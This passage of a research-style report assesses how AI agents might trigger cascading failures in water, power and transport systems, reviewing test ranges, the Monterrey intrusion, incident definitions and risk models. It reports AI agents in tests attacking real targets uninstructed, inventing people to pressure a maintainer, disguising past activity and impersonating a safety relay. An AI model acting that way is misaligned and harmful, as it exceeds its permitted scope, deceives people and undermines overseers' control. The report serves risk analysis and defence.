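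Four of the six testers sell security. Forescout, Frenos and Booz Allen gain customers if AI attackers look dangerous, and PacketViper gains them if its product appears to stop such attackers. These interests do not make the results false, and Forescout's openness about its failures makes its results more credible. Booz Allen has interests in both AI defence and AI development. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that the firm launched a product for misleading AI attackers alongside another study of AI hacking, and ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* describes its partnership with the developer of some leading models. AISI sells nothing, but it relies on developers for access to unreleased versions of their models.

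Booz Allen's score of eight out of eight does not show how often such attacks succeed, because the firm picked the objectives and built the factory, and the published accounts do not say how many runs each objective took. A model that met an objective only on its fifth try would get the same score as one that succeeded five times in a row. Another laboratory would need to repeat the test on different equipment before anyone could estimate a success rate.

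Test results also depend on the whole set-up, not just the model. In the firm's separate study of office networks, Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth of 18 models with a score of 13. When the testers paired it with better supporting software, which kept it on task and helped it recover from errors, it rivalled the leader, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. AISI likewise expected scores in its tests to rise if the models could process more text per attempt. A low score therefore shows what one set-up failed to do, and a better score may follow within weeks, as it did for Cooling Tower.

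Active defenders would affect how to interpret a success rate more than any other factor. At 3 successes in 10, an attacker has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but only a 30 per cent chance if defenders expel the attacker after the first failure. AISI put the cost of a full-length range run at about $85 with two of Anthropic's earlier models, so repeated attempts are cheap. AISI's earlier ranges, including Cooling Tower, did not penalise models for setting off alerts, so the tests gave no incentive to avoid detection.

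In tests on web applications and company-style networks, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that leading AI systems could alter their attacks to get past some defences, but left warning signals when they did so. Results also varied widely between runs. A security team might use the warning signals to expel an agent, if someone was watching. The shop in Gradignan was unattended, so a much slower attacker than Booz Allen's would have succeeded there.

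If leading models plan well 90 per cent of the time and complete an industrial range 30 per cent of the time, multiplying the rates to get 27 per cent does not give a valid measure of overall risk. The two tests used different targets and possibly different models, and completing Cooling Tower already required planning, so multiplying counts the same difficulty twice. Both tests also gave the attacker its starting access, and many real intrusions would fail to gain that access.

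None of the six tests measured whether a failure spread from one service to another. The gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory could have let one intruder disturb 14 devices, but that would have been a common-cause failure inside one factory, and no customers depended on its parts. PacketViper's equipment represented several utilities, but the company did not report in its press release whether the loss of power would have stopped the water. To measure a cascade, a laboratory would have to connect two services that need each other's output, let the first fail, and time how long the second runs on stored water, fuel or battery power. An agent that reaches the controls in 16 minutes instead of a week leaves less time to detect it, but its speed does not reduce a tank's ten-hour supply of water.

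## AI agents in live systems

In January 2026 an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area of Mexico, using two commercial AI models for much of the technical work. The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's files and asked Dragos to help analyse the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what they found.

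### Monterrey

Anthropic's model Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. The intruder asked Claude to survey the office network, and Claude found an industrial gateway on one server. The gateway passes data between a plant's controls and its office computers, and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Nobody had asked Claude to look for industrial equipment, but it rated the gateway a valuable target, studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried long lists of likely passwords on the login page.

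None of the passwords worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that the intruder had entered the control network. The attack had no known physical consequence. It does not count as a near miss either, because the intruder got no further than a login page.

Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts that Claude had written. The scripts are good evidence of what Claude attempted, but weaker evidence of what the intruder did by hand or what happened inside the plant. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), an alert for water utilities, repeated the findings a day after Dragos published them, but it relied on Dragos' account and so does not independently confirm them.

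Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, argues from this case that preventive measures such as firewalls and passwords are increasingly insufficient on their own. The case only weakly supports this, because a password kept the intruder out. Some of the company's other conclusions are less likely to help its sales. It found that the attack relied on well-known techniques, and it said it had not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in any of its real-world investigations.

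More importantly, Claude identified the gateway as a target within hours of gaining access to the office network, even though the intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. Dragos says this would normally take considerably longer by hand, but gives no measured comparison. Data thieves who would once have overlooked such a gateway may now have software that identifies it for them.

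### Agents that exceeded their task

In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing attacked real people and organisations without being told to, whereas a person directed the Monterrey attack. AISI had set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs.

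In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. Agents also sent malicious files to real people, and one left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused its accounts.

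AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The attempted route could still lead to a physical failure, because malicious code in shared software can reach companies the attacker never considered, as when NotPetya reached Maersk.

In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The ten runs in which these actions occurred are not independent events, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

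AISI contributed to the misbehaviour. It had not specifically told the agents to leave outside systems alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say whether they understood that their targets were real. General security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, warns against treating 10 in 122 as a failure rate for ordinary products.

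AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have attacked real systems during tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had exploited a real website on 29 July while Irregular, a security company, was testing them. According to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, a configuration error had given the models internet access, and they mistook the site for part of the test.

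Four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. About half reached an outside party. None of the cases is known to have had a physical consequence. The named victims include Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States, but no plant, utility or transport operator. Several others are unnamed.

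### The "control incident" category

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which defines a "control incident" as an incident in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by their operator. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and they may define the agent's task or keep the agent under human oversight. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

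An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The AISI case appears to qualify because implicit limits count, and so it doesn't matter that nobody had told the agents to leave strangers alone. Monterrey probably does not qualify, since Claude was carrying out the intrusion its user wanted. A case in which an agent obeys instructions that an outsider hid in a document does not qualify either, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed.

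An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates from an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. A control incident can also happen without a break-in. The examples in NIST, NSA and CISA's definitions include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators, so an agent with permission to run a pump for one purpose could cause a control incident by running it for another.

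The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. This differs from a physical near miss. If an agent broke out of a test and entered a waterworks' controller but never touched the pumps, that would be a control incident but only a near miss for the water supply.

A count of control incidents would be a poor substitute for a count of physical failures caused by agents. It would include unauthorised payments and messages that stopped no equipment, but omit cases where an intruder tricked an agent into stopping a pump. Counting those cases would require recording the physical outcome separately from the source of the instruction.

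The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include giving agents only the access they need and restricting their network connections to an approved list. The document recommends designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and using AI to test these controls only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. This condition would rule out a test on a network with a route to a working power station.

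### AI in industrial control

Some AI systems already work inside industrial networks with the owner's permission. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, lists established and potential uses at each level of the Purdue model. The last column of the table adds the likely effect of a mistake.

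| Level | Uses listed in the guidance | Likely effect of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers (1) | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state | Equipment may respond before anyone can check |
| Operator screens (2) | Early warnings of equipment faults | A missed fault or a needless stop |
| Site management (3) | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators | Late repairs or a bad decision |
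| Business networks (4 and 5) | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant and office data | A poor plan, usually with time to correct it |

According to the guidance, the AI used in the lower levels is typically predictive, while language models typically work in the business network, sometimes on data copied from the plant. The laboratory agents that moved a robotic arm are therefore unrepresentative of the AI most plants would have near their equipment. But the list does not show how many plants use any of these systems, and it mixes existing uses with possible ones.

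CISA's list of risks includes several that could lead to a stoppage without any attacker. A model can become less accurate as the plant changes. False alarms can distract operators or cause unnecessary downtime, and recovery may take longer if nobody can follow the model's reasoning. Operators who rely on AI may also lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and the loss might go unnoticed until the computers fail. This loss of skill could matter most for cascades, because it weakens the manual fallback that kept the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 short.

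The guidance ends with a section that stresses human decision-making, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection, according to SC Media. In separate guidance on AI agents, agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend introducing agents in stages and keeping them under human oversight (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). However, human oversight takes time, and some proposed uses of AI are attractive because the AI would act faster than people.

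### An agent that can restart a process

One such use is responding to intruders. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a defensive agent, by trial and error in a simulation, to decide for itself whether to restart a computer or a running industrial process. The agent isn't a language model, and it has run only on an emulated network with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks, all of them software.

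Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of network traffic. It cannot see the intruder, so it keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them with each new set of counts. If 200 of the 500 guesses include a corrupted tank, the agent puts the probability of corruption at 40 per cent. It then resets one computer, one tank's process or everything, or it does nothing. A reset restarts the component and changes its address and passwords, which removes the intruder but can briefly interrupt operations.

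The researchers assigned penalty points to intrusions, damage and resets, and the agent learned to keep the total low over 100 periods, or 50 minutes. A corrupted tank adds 10 points per period, and resetting its process adds 3. A computer that an intruder has entered adds 1.5 points per period, or 3.5 once the intruder has learned how the computer controls the tanks, and resetting the computer adds 2. Resetting everything adds 12.

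These numbers determine how readily software interrupts the plant. The researchers compared their agent with a simpler rule that multiplies each probability by its penalty and acts when the result passes a threshold based on the penalty for a reset. If the threshold equals the reset penalty, the rule resets a tank's process once the probability of corruption exceeds 30 per cent, because the penalty is 10 for corruption and 3 for a reset. Just above that point, about seven in ten resets would interrupt a healthy process. The same rule would leave a computer running even if it was certain that an intruder had entered, because the penalty is 1.5 for the intrusion and 2 for a reset. The trained agent plans ahead, so its thresholds would differ, but they also depend on the chosen penalties.

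In tests against three styles of attack, the best version of Le and Stadler's agent performed nearly as well as one that could see the intruder's every move. But Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent starts with a description of the attacker, because the model it uses to update its guesses includes how the attacker behaves. Le and Stadler did not test whether the agent would work on other networks or against other types of attack.

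The agent's developers have not yet considered operational safety, but they plan to add safety constraints when they test it on an industrial testbed. Restarting a water tank's controls may cause almost no disruption, but an unplanned stop at a blast furnace could cause the damage the agent was supposed to prevent. None of the three test attackers tried to provoke needless resets. An intruder who succeeded in provoking them could interrupt the process without reaching the controller.

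At Colonial Pipeline, managers took about an hour to make a similar decision, and they could weigh how a shutdown would affect filling stations. This agent decides every 30 seconds, and its penalties cover only the two tanks. If another service depended on the water, the designers would have to add a penalty for disrupting that service. Otherwise the agent would assign a restart the same penalty whether the tank supplied a car wash or a hospital.

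### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Automated vehicles have already been part of a cascading failure that began without an intruder. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo robotaxis then stopped in intersections and blocked major roads. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) reported in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that at least one city official said the robotaxis had impeded emergency vehicles.

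Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though a car sometimes requests a remote check before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed responses, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, and some cars waited in the road.

Such a backlog can form suddenly even when each car behaves as it does on an ordinary day. Suppose, as an invented example, that the remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If demand rises by two-thirds, to 100, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes.

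Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", which fits Waymo's account that the remote checks were the bottleneck. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks. That could have cut some cars off from help altogether, though Waymo blamed the number of requests.

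A little after 7 p.m., Waymo said it had suspended service across the city, and its cars were back on the roads by Sunday afternoon (Mission Local, 2025). The company had directed the cars to pull over and park so it could return them to depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. Streets were harder to clear where robotaxis blocked one another, because someone might have to move one car before another could leave.

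The power cut put out traffic signals, which disrupted the robotaxi service. The stalled cars then obstructed other traffic, including emergency services if the official was right. Traffic would have been slow anyway with so many signals dark, and the reports don't show how much of the delay the cars caused. Because the cars shared software and remote staff, they could fail together, whereas human drivers at a dark junction make mistakes independently.

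Waymo said it would update its fleet's software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. That may reduce requests in the next blackout, but a larger emergency could overload the system in another way. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should require proof that the company could handle an earthquake, which might disable power, phones and roads together.

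### How a cascade caused by an agent could go unrecorded

No AI agent is confirmed to have started a physical cascade in these incidents. A substation fire started the one in San Francisco. The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it would be for human intruders, because nobody systematically records cascades started by AI agents.

Existing registers could leave out a stoppage caused by a company's own agent. Waterfall's counts only deliberate attacks, so its compilers might exclude the stoppage as a mistake. The October practices call for organisations to share details of control incidents and near misses with the US government, but this is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They are also written for the organisations that train and test agents. A waterworks hit by somebody else's agent would see only the effects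 and might not know that an agent was involved.

After a physical failure, a plant's engineers might reasonably blame a faulty pump or a contractor, as managers at the smaller Polish heat and power plant did at first. An AI agent working through an authorised account would leave commands that looked routine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that ordinary monitoring may miss unauthorised agent actions. They added that AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the event.

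Delays in detecting or reporting incidents make them harder to investigate. Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, according to TechRadar. After a delay that long, a plant may have overwritten its logs or erased them while restoring its controllers.

Investigators can also fail to recognise that an intruder used AI. They know about Claude's role in Monterrey because they recovered the intruder's files. At most plants they would have only the commands that reached the equipment, which can look the same whether a person or a model wrote them.

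A company might also find it convenient to blame an AI agent for a failure that had an ordinary cause. Eurasia Review proposes a standard record of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence and the effects on third parties. To identify a cascade, the record would also need to include which services failed afterwards and why, but that information usually belongs to organisations that have never had contact with the agent's developer.

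## How far the historical record applies to AI agents

Nobody has measured how often AI agents stop physical services, so any estimate has to use the rate for some other group, which statisticians call a reference class. A 60-year-old smoker could use the heart attack rate for all 60-year-olds or the rate for 60-year-old smokers, which differ even though both are correct. Choosing a reference class for AI agents is harder because no group with a long record closely resembles them.

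### Four possible comparisons

An agent that does the technical work of a break-in, as Claude did in Monterrey, resembles an outside intruder. If so, most attempts should end in the office network. In the SANS survey, about 14 per cent of known security incidents degraded or stopped engineering systems, and the share for all intrusions is probably lower. The comparison fails where human limits kept the number of attempts down. A criminal group has a few skilled members who need pay and sleep and can go to prison, but anyone with enough computing power can run hundreds of copies of an agent.

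An agent that a plant has authorised to run its pumps is more like an employee than an intruder, because it doesn't need to break in and its commands look routine. On this comparison, we would expect few incidents per agent, but a high chance that each one reaches the equipment. The comparison fails because an employee works one shift at one plant and fears dismissal, while copies of an agent can work at 300 plants at once. It also gives no usable base rate, since companies rarely publish cases of harm by insiders.

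Faulty automation causes harm without a motive, and it fails the same way wherever the same conditions arise. The alarm software that failed before the 2003 blackout is an example, and the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco fit the pattern well. An ordinary program that meets an obstacle stops or repeats itself, but in the July 2026 tests, according to AISI, an agent whose malicious code was publicly challenged considered adopting a new identity to continue.

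Such conduct is a reason to treat agents as a separate class. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior", because a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. A separate class avoids misleading analogies, but it supports almost no predictions until someone has collected a record for it.

An analyst who is unsure which class an AI agent belongs to should average the risk across the possible classes, weighted by their probability, rather than use only the most likely one. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that an agent behaves like ordinary automation, with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of stopping its plant, and puts a 10 per cent probability on its belonging to a new class with a 10 per cent yearly chance. Her average is about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the figure for ordinary automation, and more than nine-tenths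 of it comes from the class she thinks unlikely.

The best comparison can also change between access and harm, so it makes sense to split the rate into stages and choose the evidence for each separately.

### Splitting the rate into factors

The yearly number of cascades equals the number of attempts multiplied by three probabilities: that an attempt reaches the controls, that this access causes a physical effect, and that the effect spreads to another service. All the figures in the table are invented.

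| Factor | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of reaching the controls | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of a physical effect once there | 5% | 5% |
| Physical failures a year | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that a failure spreads | 10% | 10% |
| Cascades a year | 1 | 10 |

If attempts rose fivefold and the chance of gaining access doubled, failures and cascades would both rise tenfold, whatever the starting figures. This assumes no change in the chance that access has a physical effect or the chance that a failure spreads. If most of the new attackers did not know what to do once they reached the controls, the chance of a physical effect might halve, and cascades would rise only fivefold. If simultaneous failures overwhelmed repair crews, the chance of spread might double, and cascades would rise twentyfold.

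The calculation also treats every extra attempt as an independent chance of success. If only 40 plants have controllers that an intruder can reach, and earlier attackers found most of them, attackers who make five times as many attempts will mostly find the same plants again.

Cyberattacks are becoming cheaper to attempt. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, mentions costs as low as $50–100 per attack. Attempts on power stations need not rise in proportion as costs fall, because most criminals want money and causing a blackout doesn't earn them any. BIS expects the effect on systemic risk to depend on economic incentives as well as on access to the best tools and enough computing power.

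AI developers base their risk thresholds on different factors. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the developer Magic chose a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks, while xAI chose more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. xAI's threshold concerns the final harm, but Magic's mainly concerns attempted attacks, so a model could cross it without any change in the number of blackouts.

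### Published models of AI-enabled attacks

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a review that came out of a workshop, found only a few publications with a method for putting numbers on these factors. Most adapt techniques from older industries. An event tree starts from one event, such as a break-in, and branches into what could happen next. The table above is a very small event tree. A fault tree starts from the final disaster and works back to its causes. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it.

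The most detailed attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which uses nine models. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. Two cover sabotage of American electricity companies by a capable state. The sabotage cuts power for hours or days to tens of thousands of customers of a regional company in one model, and to about a million customers of a much larger company in the other.

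An attacker must complete every step, and each step depends on the one before, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. In a hypothetical attack with eight steps, an 80 per cent chance at each step gives an overall chance of 17 per cent. Raising each step to 90 per cent gives 43 per cent, more than two and a half times as much.

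Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by asking how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. AI at the October 2025 level raised expected yearly damage in seven of the nine risk models. For the large electricity company, the written reasons for the estimates were consistently that such AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could.

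Those reasons came from a language model. Nine of the 43 human experts invited estimated the effect of AI, and only for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, including both electricity companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The electricity figures may therefore be too low, or the nine humans' estimates may be too high, and no outcome data exist to show which.

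In two of the models, AI appeared to reduce the risk. This was partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed the rare high values that had raised the baseline's average. Murray and colleagues also left out any response by defenders, and they had little data on failed attacks because attackers do not publicise them. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models count effects on hospitals, telecoms and factories as part of the damage per attack and have no separate factor for spread, so an analyst cannot extract a rate of cascades from them.

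The estimates are also becoming outdated as models improve. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. Two models released soon afterwards exceeded that trend. Completing longer tasks in a test does not translate directly into more break-ins, but estimates of the chance of access based on 2025 models are probably too low for models of late 2026.

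*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has a simpler model that is easier to check. It divides an assumed $500 billion of yearly cybercrime among ten routes. For ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, it multiplies 500,000 attempts by a 20 per cent chance of success and $550,000 of damage per success to get $55 billion. If AI doubled the chance of success, the damage would rise by another $55 billion. The paper describes its values as illustrative and warns against using them without independent validation to decide whether to release an AI model.

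### Test rates and an empty record

All nine of Murray and colleagues' models assume a human attacker who wants to do harm. The models cannot cover an agent that does harm uninstructed, because there were no such attackers before agents existed, and any multiple of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues point out the same difficulty for any attack without precedent.

The only published rate that seems to fill this gap comes from AISI's tests of July 2026, in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. The rate depends heavily on the mix of models. At the rates of the two models that did this, 122 runs of Mythos 5 alone would have produced about 26 cases, and 122 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol alone three or four. AISI chose the mix to compare two simulated networks, so it doesn't reflect how often companies use each model.

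The test conditions were also far more permissive than ordinary use. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so they provide much less information than 19 separate events would. If 8 per cent applied to ordinary work, a service handling a million tasks a day would produce 80,000 unsanctioned actions, but AISI reported no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

A run is also the wrong unit for a plant manager, who needs a rate per hour or year of work with access to equipment. None of the 19 actions involved industrial equipment. The tests show that an agent can behave this way without anyone telling it to deceive, so the rate is not zero.

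The lack of any confirmed cascade started by an agent is no more informative, because nobody has published how many hours agents have worked with access to industrial controls. If the total is 1,000 hours, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of three cascades per 1,000 hours, or about 26 a year for an agent running continuously. If the total is 10 million hours, the limit is one cascade in about 380 years of continuous running.

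The limit also assumes that investigators would have recognised an agent's part in every cascade. If they would recognise it in only one in ten, the limit is ten times higher, and the 380 years become 38.

### Protections that depend on time

Relief valves and hand wheels work the same way against any intruder, so the record of human intrusions should apply best to them. Other protections are computers. Modern protective relays, for example, are digital and often connected to the network. Help Net Security reported that in Booz Allen's laboratory, a model identified a relay as critical to safety and worked out a way to impersonate the device it was trying to contact, which might have let the model take control of the relay under the right conditions. Human intruders have already disabled relays, at two Polish sites in 2025. The old cases are therefore a more reliable guide for plants whose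 last line of defence is mechanical than for those that depend on software.

Other protections work only because the defenders have time to respond. In a hypothetical region, 40 pumping stations each supply a tank that holds ten hours of water, and four repair crews can each restart one station every two hours. If intruders stop one station a week, a crew restarts it long before its tank is empty. If agents stop all 40 on the same night, the crews can restart only 20 within ten hours, and the other 20 tanks run dry. With the same tanks and crews, the chance that a stopped station leads to dry taps has risen from zero to one half.

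This is the main reason to doubt that the later factors would hold. Human intruders have already attacked many sites at once, in Minnesota and in French supermarkets, so simultaneous action is not unique to agents. Agents could do it without a shared flaw, because each copy could work out its own route into a different site. Persistence would help them less where a security team is watching and can expel them. National response teams face the same limit as the repair crews. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the American government already needs to improve its handling of smaller attacks and should expand the body that coordinates its response with companies.

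Patching software also takes time. When a manufacturer publishes a patch, attackers learn that the flaw exists, and every owner who has not yet installed the patch is exposed. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, warns that AI could find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Public utilities are among the slowest to install patches because doing so disrupts their work. Industrial controllers also stay in service for decades, so if flaws are found faster, the chance of intrusion could stay higher for a long time.

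### Sites that share a model

The calculations so far treat failures at different sites as independent, which would be wrong for sites that run the same AI model. Suppose 20 sites each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. The chance that exactly *k* of them fail is C(20, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(20−*k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sites out of 20. Adding the chances for every *k* from 5 to 20 gives about a 1.4 in a million chance that five or more sites fail in the same year.

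Now suppose that a tenth of each site's risk comes from a shared fault that stops all 20 together. The shared fault then has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring each year, and each site has a separate risk of 0.9 per cent. Five or more sites now fail together about once in a thousand years, which is how often the shared fault occurs.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor (β) model. They developed it in the 1970s for nuclear plants, where one cause could disable several backup pumps. β is the share of each unit's failure risk that comes from causes common to all the units.

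| β | Yearly chance that five or more of 20 sites fail | Average failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 730,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 0.2 |

The average number of failures barely changes, so a company that tracks only the average would not notice a rise in β. Even a β of 1 per cent makes a multiple failure more than 70 times as likely. The model is crude because a real shared fault may stop only some of the sites. If the fault had a 50 per cent chance of stopping each site, it would have to occur twice as often to produce the same risk per site. Failures of five or more sites would then happen about once in 500 years, but would typically involve ten sites instead of 20.

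In an established industry, engineers estimate β by counting failures. If 100 pumps have failed and ten of those failures happened in shared events, β is about 0.1. Estimating it for sites that use the same AI model would require a record of stoppages across many sites, with the cause of each and the model version in use, and no such record is public.

Researchers could partly answer this in the laboratory by giving copies of a model the same unusual sensor readings in simulations of different plants and counting how often the copies make the same mistake. β could still be low in practice if real plants seldom see the same readings at the same time, or if each has its own mechanical limits. It could be high if the developer updates every copy on the same night. An attacker could also send the same hidden instruction to all 20 sites, so a β measured from accidents would understate the risk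 of attack. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this danger, in which a single hostile prompt makes every agent built on one model fail together, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable.

An experiment from the 1980s suggests that buying from several developers would reduce β by less than expected. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in difficult places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment in which five coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions, which again had substantial failures in common.

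Other research suggests the same. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether this holds in other domains, and it is unknown whether it holds for industrial control. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that training a leading model is so expensive that there may never be many to choose from.

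The same arithmetic applies when one AI model checks another's commands. If the first model makes a dangerous error in 1 per cent of cases and the checker independently misses 1 per cent of those errors, an error gets through once in 10,000 cases. If the two models share a tenth of their errors, one gets through about once in 900 cases. A mechanical limit or a human operator would share fewer of the first model's errors than a second model would.

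### Intent and expertise

People who expect the old rates to hold argue that few intruders ever wanted to cause a blackout, though many could have caused one or at least done some lesser harm. The intruders in Minnesota needed little skill to reach controllers that utilities had left open to the internet, and similar controllers had been open for years. On this view, lack of skill never held intruders back, so giving more people the skill changes little.

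Research on the largest attacks supports this view. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published in July 2026 by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Matthew van der Merwe examines an attack that would cost $100 billion. It would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, which he estimates is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The 2015 Ukrainian blackout affected 225,000 customers for at most six hours, so the imagined attack would involve about 12,000 times as many total hours without power.

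Van der Merwe concludes that the most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but fear retaliation. Fortune (2026) reported that the United States hacked Venezuela's grid to turn off the lights on 3 January 2026. If the report is correct, a state with the skill used it once it had a reason. Physical barriers would still limit what any attacker could do, as they did at the Norwegian dam.

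The opposing argument is that past rates were low because few people understood both hacking and industrial equipment. The intruder in Monterrey showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied that knowledge. Dragos found that work such as building and adapting the attack tools took hours instead of the traditional days or weeks. At Booz Allen's laboratory, a single run combined tasks that would previously have needed several specialists. If scarce expertise limited past attacks, a rate drawn from those years will be too low for attacks that use AI agents.

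GovAI's report also supports this side. It found no single technical obstacle to the $100 billion attack. The main constraint was coordinating different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, which large numbers of cooperating agents might one day be able to do. According to the report, a $10 billion attack would be qualitatively easier.

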